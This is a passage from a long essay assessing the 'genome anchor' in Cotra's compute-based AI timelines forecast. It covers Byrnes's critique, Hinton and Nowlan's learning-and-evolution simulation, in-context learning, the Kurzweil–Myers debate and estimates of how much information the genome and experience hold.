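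Learning a game takes much less time than learning a profession, though, and AdA provides some evidence that the difference matters. Agents that trained on up to six attempts per episode kept improving until about the thirteenth attempt and then stopped. When the team raised the training limit to 24 attempts and lengthened the memory to match, a version of the agent could keep adapting in episodes of more than half an hour. In both cases, the agents could adapt over episodes about twice as long as the longest they had trained on. Five and a half years is about 700,000 times as long as AdA's original four-minute limit.

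## The view that the genome corresponds to the learning algorithm, not the trained weights

AdA and the newer models learned unfamiliar games while their parameters stayed fixed, whereas people learn as experience keeps changing their synapses. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks this difference invalidates the genome anchor.

Byrnes raised the objection when Cotra released her draft. He said the anchor would make sense if people learned nothing after birth, because everything an adult brain can do would then come from the genome, and a search for an equally capable model would only have to cover models about as complex as the genome. But people do learn, so an adult brain contains both what the genome supplied and what decades of experience added. A surgeon's knowledge of anatomy, for example, isn't in the surgeon's DNA. The length of the genome therefore doesn't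 limit how much a trained model has to hold.

Byrnes (2021) made a rough comparison of the genome and the brain in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. The genome takes up less than a gigabyte, only a fraction of which could encode knowledge, while the neocortex (the brain's outer layer) has more than 100 trillion synapses. He later corrected the comparison after a reader pointed out that the number of synapses doesn't measure stored information, since any number of synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. Byrnes still thinks almost all of a person's knowledge comes from learning, even on very cautious assumptions about how much the synapses hold.

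### Two ways of matching brains to machine learning

In Byrnes's view, Cotra matched the wrong parts of biology to the wrong parts of machine learning. He proposed a different set of pairs.

| In biology | Cotra's match | Byrnes's match |
|---|---|---|
| The genome | The weights of a trained model | The architecture, learning algorithm and hyperparameters |
| One lifetime | One training episode, which gives one data point | One whole training run |
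| An adult's synapses | The model's internal state during an episode | The weights of a trained model |
| Natural selection over many generations | One whole training run | Researchers trying out designs and adjusting them |

Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the number of layers in a network or the size of each adjustment to its weights. Byrnes compared the genome to the code repository that a programmer writes to train a game-playing agent. The code is short, the network starts with no knowledge, and training sets the weights. Because animals are born with instincts, Byrnes placed the truth somewhere between the two columns, though much closer to his own.

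Cotra's genome anchor accounts for learning within a lifetime by using long episodes that reward models for learning well during them. But the weights stay fixed until the episode ends, so the model has to keep what it learns in its activations, the temporary numbers it calculates as it runs. Cotra and Byrnes therefore disagree about where a lifetime of learning is stored. If it is stored in activations, the weights only have to encode a method of learning, and a genome's worth of them might be enough, whereas storing it in the weights requires enough of them to hold what the model learns.

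Biologists who model evolution with neural networks face a similar choice. Midler and Vazquez (2026) treat evolution as setting the starting point from which a network learns. They contrast this with genetic algorithms, which test a population of networks, copy the best ones and randomly change the copies' weights. Genetic algorithms can master complex tasks about as well as gradient descent, but the networks improve only through selection, which Midler and Vazquez compare to freezing an animal's synapses. Cotra's match between the genome and the weights also keeps the weights fixed for a lifetime, though the model can still learn through its activations.

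### How many lifetimes researchers would need

On Byrnes's match, the cost depends on how many full training runs researchers need before one works. He guessed 10 to 100, and admitted that he had no particular basis for the guess. One lifetime of brain computation is about 1e24 FLOP, so the total is:

10 × 1e24 = 1e25 FLOP

100 × 1e24 = 1e26 FLOP

At the report's 2020 price, this costs between $100 million and $1 billion. The genome anchor's median is at least 30 million times higher.

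That calculation uses the raw lifetime figure. With Cotra's adjusted figure of 1e28 FLOP, 10 to 100 runs take 1e29 to 1e30 FLOP and cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion. This is still at least 3,000 times less compute than the genome anchor. One reader of the exchange estimated by eye that it would give a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2035, with Cotra's other assumptions unchanged.

Byrnes preferred the lower starting point. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, also from 2021, he argued that Cotra's thousandfold allowance for human artefacts usually being worse than natural ones counts the same inefficiency twice. By his figures, a computer performing the brain's 1e15 FLOP per second would draw roughly 200 kilowatts, against 20 watts for a brain, so an estimate in FLOP already includes a 10,000-fold loss of efficiency. Multiplying by another thousand would bring the power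 to 200 megawatts.

He expected the true compute requirement to fall below 1e24 FLOP once engineers had refined the algorithm, because a program can reproduce what a circuit does without simulating its neurons. For example, some circuits send a wave of activity around a loop repeatedly, and a programmer could replace all the neurons in such a circuit with a single line of code that calculates a sine wave.

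By then he had also lowered his guess about the number of runs to as few as one or two, plus many smaller studies. He believed that OpenAI had trained the full-size GPT-3 only once, after choosing its hyperparameters by extrapolating from smaller models. Quintin Pope similarly writes, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, that AI companies tune their methods on small models before a single large run and do little searching over architectures. On this point, Byrnes's analogy describes real AI development better than Cotra's does.

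Byrnes's low figure is weakest in its assumption about data. An ordinary network with 3e14 parameters needs about 6.5e14 data points on the higher of Cotra's two data rules. At one second per data point, that is 650,000 lifetimes of experience. The lower requirement in Cotra's full model still comes to about 15,000 lifetimes. A brain has a similar number of synapses and learns from one lifetime. Byrnes's figure therefore requires a learning algorithm that needs tens or hundreds of thousands of times less data than the formula implies for an ordinary network. In his post on the lifetime anchor, he explicitly supposed that the brain uses a fundamentally different algorithm from deep neural networks, one that people could understand but haven't yet discovered, and he said he didn't fully believe this.

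Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% partly because companies could already afford such a run and hadn't produced transformative AI. That evidence soon grew stronger when Google trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5e24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, or two and a half raw lifetimes. Byrnes replied that companies can't run an algorithm until someone invents it. This is a fair answer, and AdA is a small example of a learner that was affordable before anyone had the method. But if he is right, the date of transformative AI depends mostly on when someone has the right idea, which we can't predict from an estimate of compute.

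Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, also rejected the genome anchor, but not because he preferred Byrnes's match. In 2022 Shah complained about people who expected him to shorten his timelines after every impressive AI result. When somebody suggested that such results might change how he weighted Cotra's anchors, Shah answered that he would "completely ignore the genome anchor" and that he didn't much believe the lifetime or evolution anchors either, because the neural network anchors had a better structure. He had more or less adopted the report's timelines when it came out, so a person can accept the forecast without the genome anchor, but he gave no separate argument against that anchor.

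### A search inside a search

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* distinguishes an inner algorithm from an outer one, using the example of an AI that learns to play Pac-Man. The inner algorithm takes the screen as input and chooses moves. The outer algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, edits the inner one so that it plays better. In evolution, the outer algorithm is natural selection, which edited the brain by editing the genome.

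The brain is more complicated than the Pac-Man player because it is itself a learner. Natural selection shaped a learning process, which then shapes an adult's knowledge and habits. Biology therefore has two searches, a slow one over genomes and a fast one within each life. Cotra compares gradient descent to the slow search, while Byrnes compares it to the fast one.

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated evolution and learning together. Each organism has a small neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. A 1 puts the connection in, a 0 leaves it out, and a question mark installs a switch that the organism can open or close during its life. Only one arrangement of the connections, out of 2^20 (about a million), improves the organism's chances of reproducing. On each learning trial the organism sets its switches at random, and it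 keeps the good arrangement if it finds it.

Without learning, natural selection cannot favour a partly correct network, because 19 correct connections are worth no more than none. With learning, an organism with ten correct genes and ten question marks has only 1,024 settings to try, so a thousand trials would give it about a 62% chance of finding the right one. An organism with twelve correct genes and eight question marks would find it sooner, so selection can favour it, although neither organism was born with a working network. In a later commentary that includes its own simulation, Conor Houghton describes this as giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

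In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, organisms that could learn solved the problem after far fewer than a million births, while those that couldn't learn never solved it. Finding the solution by chance wouldn't have helped the non-learners much. If one were born with all 20 correct genes, mating with an ordinary partner would usually break up the combination in its offspring, so it could expect fewer than one equally good descendant in the next generation.

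Nothing that an organism learns in this simulation passes directly into its genes. Selection can slowly replace question marks with correct fixed genes, but the pressure weakens as fewer question marks remain. An organism with three question marks has only eight settings to try, so it loses little by leaving them to learning. The genome can therefore leave some connections unspecified as long as learning reliably sets them. Hinton and Nowlan add that the argument doesn't depend on having one gene per connection. A gene could change the probabilities of many connections, and learning would still guide the evolutionary search.

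This supports Byrnes's claim that one shouldn't infer the size of the finished network from the size of the genome. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* (1990) states the more general idea that genes specify the coarse features of a nervous system, and that experience refines them in an environment that contains more information than genes can represent.

The simulation also helps explain how natural selection's search could succeed at all. Hinton and Nowlan calculated that a learning trial can be almost as useful to evolution as producing and testing a new organism, and a trial uses far fewer resources. But they chose an extreme case, with a single good network and no reward for networks that came close. They conceded that learning adds much less when small genetic improvements already bring small rewards.

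The organism must also have a way to recognise a good network before learning can help it find one. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from experience, and a steering subsystem, which supplies the rewards that indicate success. So even if the genome corresponds to the learning algorithm, as Byrnes suggests, it must also specify some goals.

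### Whether training could discover a learning algorithm

Cotra's match requires gradient descent to produce a model that learns by itself. Recurrent networks provide a small-scale example of how this can work. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. Suppose researchers train one on thousands of short games, each with two new slot machines whose odds are not in its input. Gradient descent changes the network's weights between games but not during them. To score well, the network has to record in its hidden state which machine has paid out and use that record to choose. After training, it can learn the odds of new machines without any change to its weights.

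This is a form of meta-learning, a term researchers also use for methods in which an outer search adjusts the hyperparameters or starting weights and ordinary gradient descent does the inner learning. Byrnes said in 2021 that the meta-learning research he knew was of this more modest kind, where people design the learning algorithm and an automated search tunes a few settings. He argued that humans had invented every well-known learning algorithm, including all the main parts of AlphaStar's.

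He thought this made sense because automated search works best for programs that run quickly and are too complicated for a person to write. An image classifier fits because it runs in milliseconds and has to capture what trucks look like from every angle. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may take weeks to run on a supercomputer and relies on fairly simple principles, such as that patterns tend to recur and that things are made of other things.

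The length of each run is a serious problem for the genome anchor. Byrnes expected an early version of such a learner to need at least weeks or months of real time to build an understanding of the world from scratch. The anchor's median implies about 1.7 billion episodes. Even if a developer ran a million at once, the 1,700 rounds would take about 140 years at a month each. Byrnes concluded that nobody would wait for gradient descent, and that programmers would instead examine the result of each run, form a hypothesis about what had gone wrong and redesign the algorithm by hand.

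Byrnes also expected an algorithm found by search to run slowly. A programmer writing code to sort a list can use the chip's fast instructions for comparing numbers. A neural network would have to sort the list mostly by multiplying matrices, and no existing compiler could detect that it was sorting and rewrite it to run faster. The slowdown would be small for tasks that suit matrix multiplication, but he thought the brain uses several very different kinds of calculation.

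He also argues that training a model to have a lot of knowledge conflicts with training it to learn. A model trained to answer questions about a new biology textbook is rewarded both for what it already knows and for learning from the book, and the more it already knows, the less it gains by learning. Evolution avoided this conflict because a genome is far too small to store that much knowledge, so an animal that needs to understand its surroundings has to learn about them. A model with only 7.5e8 parameters would be under similar pressure to learn. His argument is therefore a reason to want the compact architecture that Cotra doubted anyone could build, even though he is one of the anchor's main critics. The disadvantage is that such a model would have to acquire its knowledge again in every episode, so the episodes would have to be long.

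### Learning inside a language model

Defenders of Cotra's match can point to in-context learning in language models. A language model given a few examples of an unfamiliar task in its input can often continue the pattern, although its weights don't change. Gradient descent is the outer loop and produces the weights. An inner loop produces whatever the model works out from its input, which exists as activations.

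Byrnes had considered this possibility for recurrent networks and doubted that it could match the brain's ratio of synapses to genome size. The brain has at least 130,000 synapses for every byte of the genome, while a recurrent network normally has more weights than hidden-state activations. For example, an LSTM (a common type of recurrent network) with 1,000 units and 1,000 inputs per step has about 8 million weights but carries only 2,000 numbers from one step to the next.

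Most current language models are transformers, which don't have a hidden state of fixed size. A transformer processes text as tokens and stores some numbers for each one, so that it can consult them when it processes later tokens. This store is called the cache, and it grows with the text. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, has 16 layers. For every token, each layer stores eight "keys" and eight "values", and each of these is a list of 64 numbers. The model accepts about 128,000 tokens:

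2 × 16 × 8 × 64 = 16,384 numbers per token

16,384 × 128,000 ≈ 2.1e9 numbers

The model has about 1.24e9 weights, and a full cache holds 1.7 times as many numbers. The cache size exceeds the number of weights at around 75,000 tokens. Byrnes was right about ordinary recurrent networks, but networks in general don't have to have more weights than activations.

The proportions are still very different from a brain's. The cache would need about six billion tokens to hold 1e14 numbers, the low estimate for the number of human synapses. That is nearly 50,000 times as many tokens as the model accepts.

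Counting the numbers in the cache also exaggerates what the model has learned. The cache is computed from the weights and the text, so only the text adds new information. Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token in the text carries at most 17 bits. The full 128,000-token text therefore supplies at most 2.2 million bits, or about 270 kilobytes, spread across the cache's two billion numbers. The genome can hold nearly 2,800 times as much. Even if each weight held only one bit, the weights would hold over 500 times as much as the text.

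So the cache resolves his narrow question about the number of activations, but not his original objection. An adult brain probably holds far more information from experience than from the genome, whereas this model holds most of its information in the weights and very little from the current text.

Byrnes acknowledged that GPT-3 learns in a limited sense, since its earlier layers can pick something up from the input and its later layers can apply it. He didn't think this was enough for general intelligence, because the model couldn't keep expanding its knowledge beyond its context without further training. A comment on Pope's post similarly argues that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would permanently add to their knowledge of mathematics, but that nobody knew how to make a language model's weights keep improving in the same way.

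Limited context is less of a barrier than this suggests. On *ARC-AGI-3*, models got much better at new games when they could keep their earlier reasoning and condense their history as it grew. Models can use written notes to carry over a lot of learning from one stretch of work to the next without changing their weights. This is strong evidence against the view that gradient descent can't produce a capable learner.

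The success of language models is much weaker evidence for the genome anchor than for the comparison with evolution. A language model's weights hold both an ability to learn, as the genome does in Cotra's analogy, and a great many facts, as the synapses do in Byrnes's. Byrnes had described this combination as the case where the comparison with evolution was most likely to work, but he doubted that anyone would achieve it. Developers now largely have, so the comparison looks better than he expected. But a model that stores what it has learned in its weights needs enough parameters to hold it, and the size of the genome doesn't indicate how many.

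The long-horizon data reading avoids this problem because it uses the genome only to count the lessons that require years of feedback. Byrnes's match could still undermine this reading, because if researchers write the learning algorithm themselves, gradient descent doesn't have to find it from those lessons.

### Whether a short genome means a simple algorithm

In Byrnes's comparison, genome size still matters because it limits how complicated the brain's innate learning algorithm can be. This assumes that the genome supplies nearly all of the design, though some people think that the cell and the womb contribute more. Eric Baum's book *What Is Thought?* (2004) also treats the mind as the product of a compact program written in DNA. If the program is short, perhaps researchers could discover it.

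*Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) gives a separate reason to expect simple innate machinery. Before a network is trained, a programmer can't write code to find its concept of a tree, because nobody knows where or how the network will store it. If the cortex starts out more or less random, the genome has the same problem with a concept such as death. It can attach a reflex to signals from the eye, whose wiring is predictable, but it probably can't include a circuit that detects thoughts about death. It can also specify the general layout, the broad systems for learning and reward, and settings for each region.

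A critical review below that post argues that this underestimates the genome. Older parts of the brain controlled bodily reactions such as fear before the cortex evolved, and the cortex learns partly by predicting those reactions. As the cortex formed concepts, they would become attached to these older circuits. For example, the thought of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon produces fear in the body. If the review is right, the genome can influence complicated thoughts without locating them in the brain, which would fit well with a short genome.

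By 2025 Byrnes no longer considered genome size his best argument for a simple algorithm. He relied more on people's ability to learn rocket engineering. Nothing in the environment of early humans resembled it, so evolution can't have prepared the brain for its details. The brain must therefore be using principles general enough to work almost anywhere, and he doubted that such principles could be very intricate. He thought researchers would probably find the algorithm within 25 years. They wouldn't need to understand the whole brain, since much of it does things an AI doesn't need to do, such as choosing which muscles to contract to vomit.

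The argument from rockets seems better than the argument from length. A limit of 750 megabytes is very loose. Five thousand lines of training code take up perhaps 200 kilobytes, so the genome has room for an algorithm thousands of times longer. And even a short program can be hard to find. The correct genes in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation amount to only 20 bits, but natural selection found them only when the organisms could learn, which gave partly correct genomes an advantage. Researchers looking for the brain's learning algorithm will also depend on partly correct ideas being useful. So far they have been, because incomplete ideas about learning have often produced programs that worked a little better than earlier ones.

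## The view that counting genomic bits measures the wrong thing

Cotra and Byrnes match the genome to different parts of an AI system, but both treat its length as a measure of how much design a brain needs. Some biologists and philosophers reject this because a genome does nothing without a cell to read it and an environment for the organism to develop in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objects that engineers won't build minds the way evolution did, so biological quantities don't constrain them.

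### A million lines of code

In 2010 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued that about a million lines of code might be enough to simulate a human brain. Myers quotes his arithmetic in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. Kurzweil started from the genome's six billion bits, which he rounded to 800 million bytes. Removing repetition and compressing the rest leaves about 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that to the brain, and 25 million bytes is about a million lines at 25 bytes each. Using 25 million as the parameter count instead of Cotra's 7.5e8 would lower the genome anchor's median about fifteenfold, to 2e32 FLOP.

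Kurzweil gives a similar figure in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, where he puts the useful part of the genome at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. He estimates that a full list of the brain's connections would be a million times larger than the genome. He explains the gap by saying that the genome specifies processes that start from random wiring and then organise themselves.

PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, called Kurzweil's premise "utterly false". In his view, the genome holds a set of molecular tools and some conditional rules for using them, and the brain arises from interactions among billions of cells. He regards the genome as data and development as the program. His example was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's compression would reduce to about 12 bytes. RHEB switches one group of proteins on and another off, which helps control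 how cells multiply. Biologists learned this by experiment, and nobody could have worked it out from the sequence.

Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed using the genome to reverse-engineer the brain. He was answering people who thought a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code. He also pointed out how repetitive the brain's structure is. The cerebellum, which helps with skills such as catching a ball, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times.

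Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, answered that the genome's size doesn't limit how much information a brain can contain, because development adds information. He compared this to counting the transistors in an Intel chip, which doesn't show how much information is in the games and word processors that run on it. He added that cortical neurons of the same type all differ in shape and connections, that these differences matter, and that the genome doesn't specify them.

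Myers is right about the chip, but an embryo is different. Software comes from outside the chip, because programmers write it. Proteins interacting inside an embryo aren't an outside source in that sense, because their behavior follows from the proteins themselves, their arrangement and the laws of physics. If development adds information the way software does, we should be able to say where that information comes from and roughly how much there is.

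His point about difficulty is stronger. A short design can be very hard to understand, and Kurzweil had used its length to support a forecast of when people would understand it. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) took a position between the two men on forecasting, but agreed with Myers that Kurzweil hadn't measured how much of the brain scientists already understood. So far, studying the brain has mostly uncovered more complexity.

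### Dinosaur DNA in an ostrich

A reader raised a similar objection to the genome anchor when Byrnes and others were discussing it online. The reader argued that if we had the DNA of a small dinosaur, we probably couldn't grow one with an ostrich as the mother, because the genome is only half of the code and the other half is the cell and the womb that read it.

The same reader then offered a counterargument, that nearly all of the information must be in the genes because one kind of womb can produce every member of a species. This doesn't quite follow, as someone pointed out in reply, because the womb might supply a great deal of information that is the same for everybody. Premature babies are better evidence, since some born very early turn out neurologically normal. This suggests that the womb contributes nothing essential in the last 10 to 15 weeks of pregnancy. It is also hard to see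 how a womb could deliver the instructions a brain needs, such as which type of neuron in one region should connect to which type in another.

Byrnes has since given a more general answer. Genomes also specify the machinery of the cell and the womb, so the machinery doesn't add to the total. This seems mostly right, except that no genome has ever built a cell from nothing, because every egg comes from an earlier cell. Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, have a similar problem. A compiler written in its own language needs an older working compiler to translate it.

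But the machinery that reads DNA can't contain much information about brains, because yeast has much the same basic machinery and no brain. The dinosaur example does show that a genome is useless to anyone who lacks the matching reader. Under Cotra's architecture interpretation, researchers would have to invent that reader themselves.

The philosophical version of the objection is called developmental systems theory. In *The Ontogeny of Information* (2000, revised from the 1985 edition), Oyama argues that nature is the product of development and nurture is the process that produces it, rather than the two being competing influences on a person. Stegmann (2012), in *Varieties of Parity*, describes the theory as a loose set of views whose central theme is that organisms inherit much more than DNA. Its supporters also tend to doubt that genes carry information for development. In Oyama's version,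 the information behind any trait lies in both the genes and the environment, so nobody can meaningfully sort traits into genetic and environmental ones.

If Oyama is right, the question of how much of the brain's design is in the genome has no answer, and the genome anchor relies on a quantity that doesn't exist. However, two things can be equally necessary without being equally informative. Every embryo needs oxygen, for example, but the instruction to supply it contains very little information.

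A more modest form of the theory is a stronger objection to the anchor. Cotra's analogy depends on how much natural selection had to specify. If animals also inherit nests, habitats and habits their parents teach them, and selection acts on those too, the count should include them. That would raise the number of parameters by an amount people could at least try to estimate.

### What growth adds

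Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist at the Free University of Berlin, studies how genes wire the brains of flies. According to the publisher's summary of his book *The Self-Assembling Brain*, he argues that the information in a neural network has to unfold through a process that takes time and energy, without shortcuts. In an interview about the book (Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* (2022)), he said that some AI researchers, including Jürgen Schmidhuber, treat the genome's size of one gigabyte as a reason to ignore the genome and rely on learning. Hiesinger draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that growth must be doing something important because the genome is so small and the brain's wiring is so complicated.

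Hiesinger's main example is Rule 110, a simple mathematical system that starts with a row of black and white squares and adds new rows underneath. The colour of each new square depends on the three squares above it, which can form eight patterns, so eight bits are enough to state the rule. Starting from a single black square, the rule produces an intricate triangle of about 500,000 squares in a thousand rows. Mathematicians have proved that, given a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can. Hiesinger concludes that the only way to find out what row 1,000 looks like is to generate all the rows before it.

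The proof is a little weaker than that. It rules out a general method for predicting everything the rule will ever do from every starting row, but some particular rows may still have a shortcut. Hiesinger also said that Rule 110 is far too simple to be a good model of a developing brain. He uses it only to show how much structure a tiny code can produce.

The triangle example also shows the difference between the length of a description and the work of carrying it out. Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down with the best available code. You could send the triangle to a friend who already knew how such rules work by sending the rule, the starting row and the number of rows, which takes a few dozen bits. The friend would then have to colour half a million squares, but that work adds nothing to the length of the message. In the same way, a brain can take years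 to grow and still have a description not much longer than its genome.

Chance does add bits to an exact description of one person's brain, which would have to list every accident of its growth, including the odd shapes of neurons that Myers had in mind. But a description of a working brain needs only the rules and an instruction to vary the details at random. Experiments on flies suggest that many of the details don't matter much. Hiesinger says that researchers can kill half the cells in part of a fly's visual system early in development, and the remaining cells fill the space and produce a normal result.

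Hiesinger's claim about shortcuts is the part of his argument that bears on AI. To imitate biology, a programmer would have to mutate an artificial genome, run it through perhaps a few hundred steps of development, test the resulting network, and start again. Hiesinger said this takes orders of magnitude more computation than ordinary training and had never given better results. He accepted that nobody needs it for a single task such as recognising faces, but thought that general intelligence might require it. Language models have since become very capable across a wide range of tasks without any growth process. So there seem to be other ways to get general ability, even if there may be no quicker way to get a butterfly's brain.

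Cotra's formula has no term for growth, but on the architecture reading the computer would have to generate the large network again whenever training changed the parameters. This might add little computation. Each data point already takes about 1.7e24 FLOP, or 17 billion operations for each of 1e14 synapses, so growth would double the total only if it took that many operations again. A simple wiring rule would need far fewer, though simulating the molecules in every cell could take far more.

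### How much comes from outside the genome

Any extra information in a brain must therefore come from chance or from a source other than its DNA. One candidate is epigenetic marks, the chemical tags on DNA and its packaging that affect which genes a cell uses. Byrnes believes they hold much less design information than the genome, though he invited correction. Even one on-off mark on every base pair would add only 3e9 bits, half of what the DNA can hold, and mammals erase most of these marks early in each generation.

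Brain activity before birth probably adds almost no information. Waves of activity sweep through the developing brain before the senses supply any input, and they change how neurons connect. Hiesinger describes this as the brain learning from itself. But he also says that the genetic program produces the waves, so they are part of growth and bring in no information from outside.

Experience is the largest source and the hardest to measure. Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people take in and act on only about 10 bits per second. A fast typist types two five-character words a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Memory contests give similar results. One champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. A pack has about 2^226 possible orders, so that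 is about 18 bits per second. Another memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second.

A person acquiring 10 bits per second, day and night, for a hundred years would acquire about 3e10 bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. That is five times the genome's maximum capacity of 6e9 bits. At the same rate, someone awake for 16 hours a day would pass that capacity at about age 29.

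Zheng and Meister multiply the brain's 1e14 synapses by about 5 bits each to get a capacity of 5e14 bits, roughly 80,000 times that of the genome. They call this a vast overestimate of what a brain stores, because it assumes that every possible combination of connections would make a working brain. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, repeats the comparison and lists reasons to doubt that synapses hold long-term memories at all. For example, fly larvae that learn to avoid a smell still avoid it after metamorphosis, although the relevant synapses break down during it. If memories are stored elsewhere, counting synapses doesn't measure the brain's capacity either.

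Language and culture reach a person through the senses, so the total for experience already includes them. Zheng and Meister estimate the information rate of listening to English at about 13 bits per second. At that rate, eight hours of listening a day for twenty years would supply 2.7e9 bits, nearly half of what the genome can hold.

| Source | Bits |
|---|---|
| Genome, at two bits per base pair | at most 6e9 |
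| Epigenetic marks, at one per base pair | at most 3e9 |
| Listening to speech for 8 hours a day over 20 years | 2.7e9 |
| All experience over 100 years, at 10 bits per second | 3e10 |
| Synapses, at 5 bits each | at most 5e14 |

The weak point in this table is the rate of 10 bits per second. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, it measures how quickly a person settles the outcome of a task. In typing, the choice of key counts but the force of the press doesn't, because it doesn't change the text. The eyes take in about a billion bits per second, and the 10-bit rate doesn't directly measure how much of that leaves a lasting trace in the brain. If only a millionth did, a person would acquire 1,000 bits per second and after a century would have over 500 times as much information as the genome holds.

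Zheng and Meister reply that nobody has made a convincing proposal for how so much information could get in unnoticed. They discuss an experiment in which kittens raised among vertical stripes saw edge orientations spanning only about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. Zheng and Meister estimate that this change contains log2(180/40), or about 2 bits, of information. That seems too low for what the kittens learned, because stating the centre and width of the new range to the nearest degree would take about 15 bits, though that is still tiny. The same adjustment applies all over the visual field, so the brain doesn't have to learn it separately at each point.

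The kittens show that a lot of rewiring can reflect very little information, but not that all unconscious learning is like this. A brain might also pick up a great many specific details that aren't general statistics, such as the look of a particular street or the sound of a friend's voice, without anyone testing for them.

Because of this uncertainty, adding learning to the genome's total could put the estimate almost anywhere between the genome anchor and the neural network hypotheses. Suppose a model had to store a century of experience as well as the genome, at one byte per parameter. At 10 bits per second, it would need about 4.7e9 parameters, and training would take about four times as much compute as with 7.5e8. At 1,000 bits per second, it would need about 4e11 parameters and 150 times the compute, which is still within the range Cotra allowed. If experience used the synapses' full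 storage capacity, the model would need about 6e13 parameters, a fifth of Cotra's central guess for an ordinary network.

### Whether biology binds engineers

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that Cotra's whole method is wrong, whichever biological quantity goes into it. In his view, the computation needed to build an AI depends on how much its builders know, which changes every year. Biology provides a single example of what evolution needed, and evolution is a blind process that works very differently from an engineer.

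Yudkowsky compares the report with roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast. Moravec estimated from the retina that the brain performs about 1e13 operations per second, and predicted human-level AI around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008 without producing human-level AI. Yudkowsky thinks later forecasters kept repeating Moravec's mistake with different quantities. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

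The comparison with watts is a good objection to an estimate of processing power, but a weaker one to an estimate based on genome length. Power consumption depends on the hardware, but a description can in principle be copied from one kind of hardware to another. If 750 megabytes of DNA, plus a cell to read it, can specify a brain that learns as people do, then a program for such a learner exists, whatever methods engineers use. That program need be no longer than the DNA plus a description of the cell and the relevant physics.

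But we can't infer from the existence of a short program how many parameters the first successful AI will have or how much computation it will take to find them, and Cotra's formula needs both numbers. Yudkowsky makes a good objection here, suggesting that the report's quantities might not even describe the first successful design, which could include large parts that aren't neural networks. Engineers might write by hand something that evolution had to search for, or they might use a trillion parameters because parameters are cheap.

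Karnofsky, who worked with Cotra at Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had mistaken the report's purpose. The report doesn't assume that developers will follow any of its routes. Once they can afford one route that works, somebody will probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one, so the estimate is a soft upper limit on when transformative AI arrives. Yudkowsky had already answered that the route might not work at all. He suspected that scaling up the GPT design with the training methods of the time would stall at about the level of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something close to that design was a strong contender. Language models have since gone far beyond GPT-4 with new training methods but the same basic approach, so Karnofsky was closer to being right.

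His defence helps the genome anchor less than it helps the neural network hypotheses. A route sets an upper limit only if people could follow it once they had the money. Developers know how to make an ordinary network bigger, but nobody knows how to build the genome-sized architecture. The long-horizon data reading avoids that problem, but it sets a limit only if networks can store long-horizon behaviour about as compactly as DNA does.

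Yudkowsky also objected to the assumption that such estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low. Knowledge accumulates, so he expected later methods to need less computation than the forecasters supposed. That is a fair criticism of the overall compute estimate, but Cotra's symmetrical range for the parameter count is easier to defend. Less compact storage and a lifetime of learning would raise the count, while any DNA unrelated to the brain would lower it.

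## How much information the human genome holds about the brain

Cotra thought the figure of 750 megabytes for the whole genome was "not very uncertain", and it is still nearly right as a count of DNA letters. *The complete sequence of a human genome* (2022) describes a gapless sequence of the 22 ordinary chromosomes and the X. It is 3,054,815,472 base pairs long, or 764 megabytes at two bits each. Using that number would raise the anchor's compute estimate by about 1.5%.

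The harder problem is working out how many of those megabytes selection had to get right, and how many of them concern the brain.

### Repeats and compression

Repeats make up 53.9% of the complete human genome sequence, or 1.65 billion base pairs, according to *Recent insights into crosstalk between genetic parasites and their host genome*. Many are transposable elements, stretches of DNA that copied themselves from place to place and mostly stopped working long ago. Repeats also make up 92% of the 182 million base pairs missing from the older reference sequence, so completing the genome added little that was new. Without any repeats, 1.4 billion base pairs would remain, or 351 megabytes. Excluding every repeat removes slightly too much, because some have acquired uses.

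DNA is hard to compress. Li, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *DNA-COMPACT*, compressed bacterial DNA to 1.72 bits per base and yeast DNA to 1.84, a saving of 8 to 14% from the uncompressed 2 bits. The human genome has more repeats and should compress better, but not nearly as well as a text file with the same paragraph pasted in a thousand times. Most of its repeats are old, and each copy has picked up its own random mutations, which a compressor has to store.

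Kurzweil estimates that the genome compresses to 50 megabytes, or about 0.13 bits per base. Even if we deleted every repeat and stored the rest as compactly as yeast DNA, it would still take up about 320 megabytes. To reach 50, we would also have to delete much of the remaining sequence.

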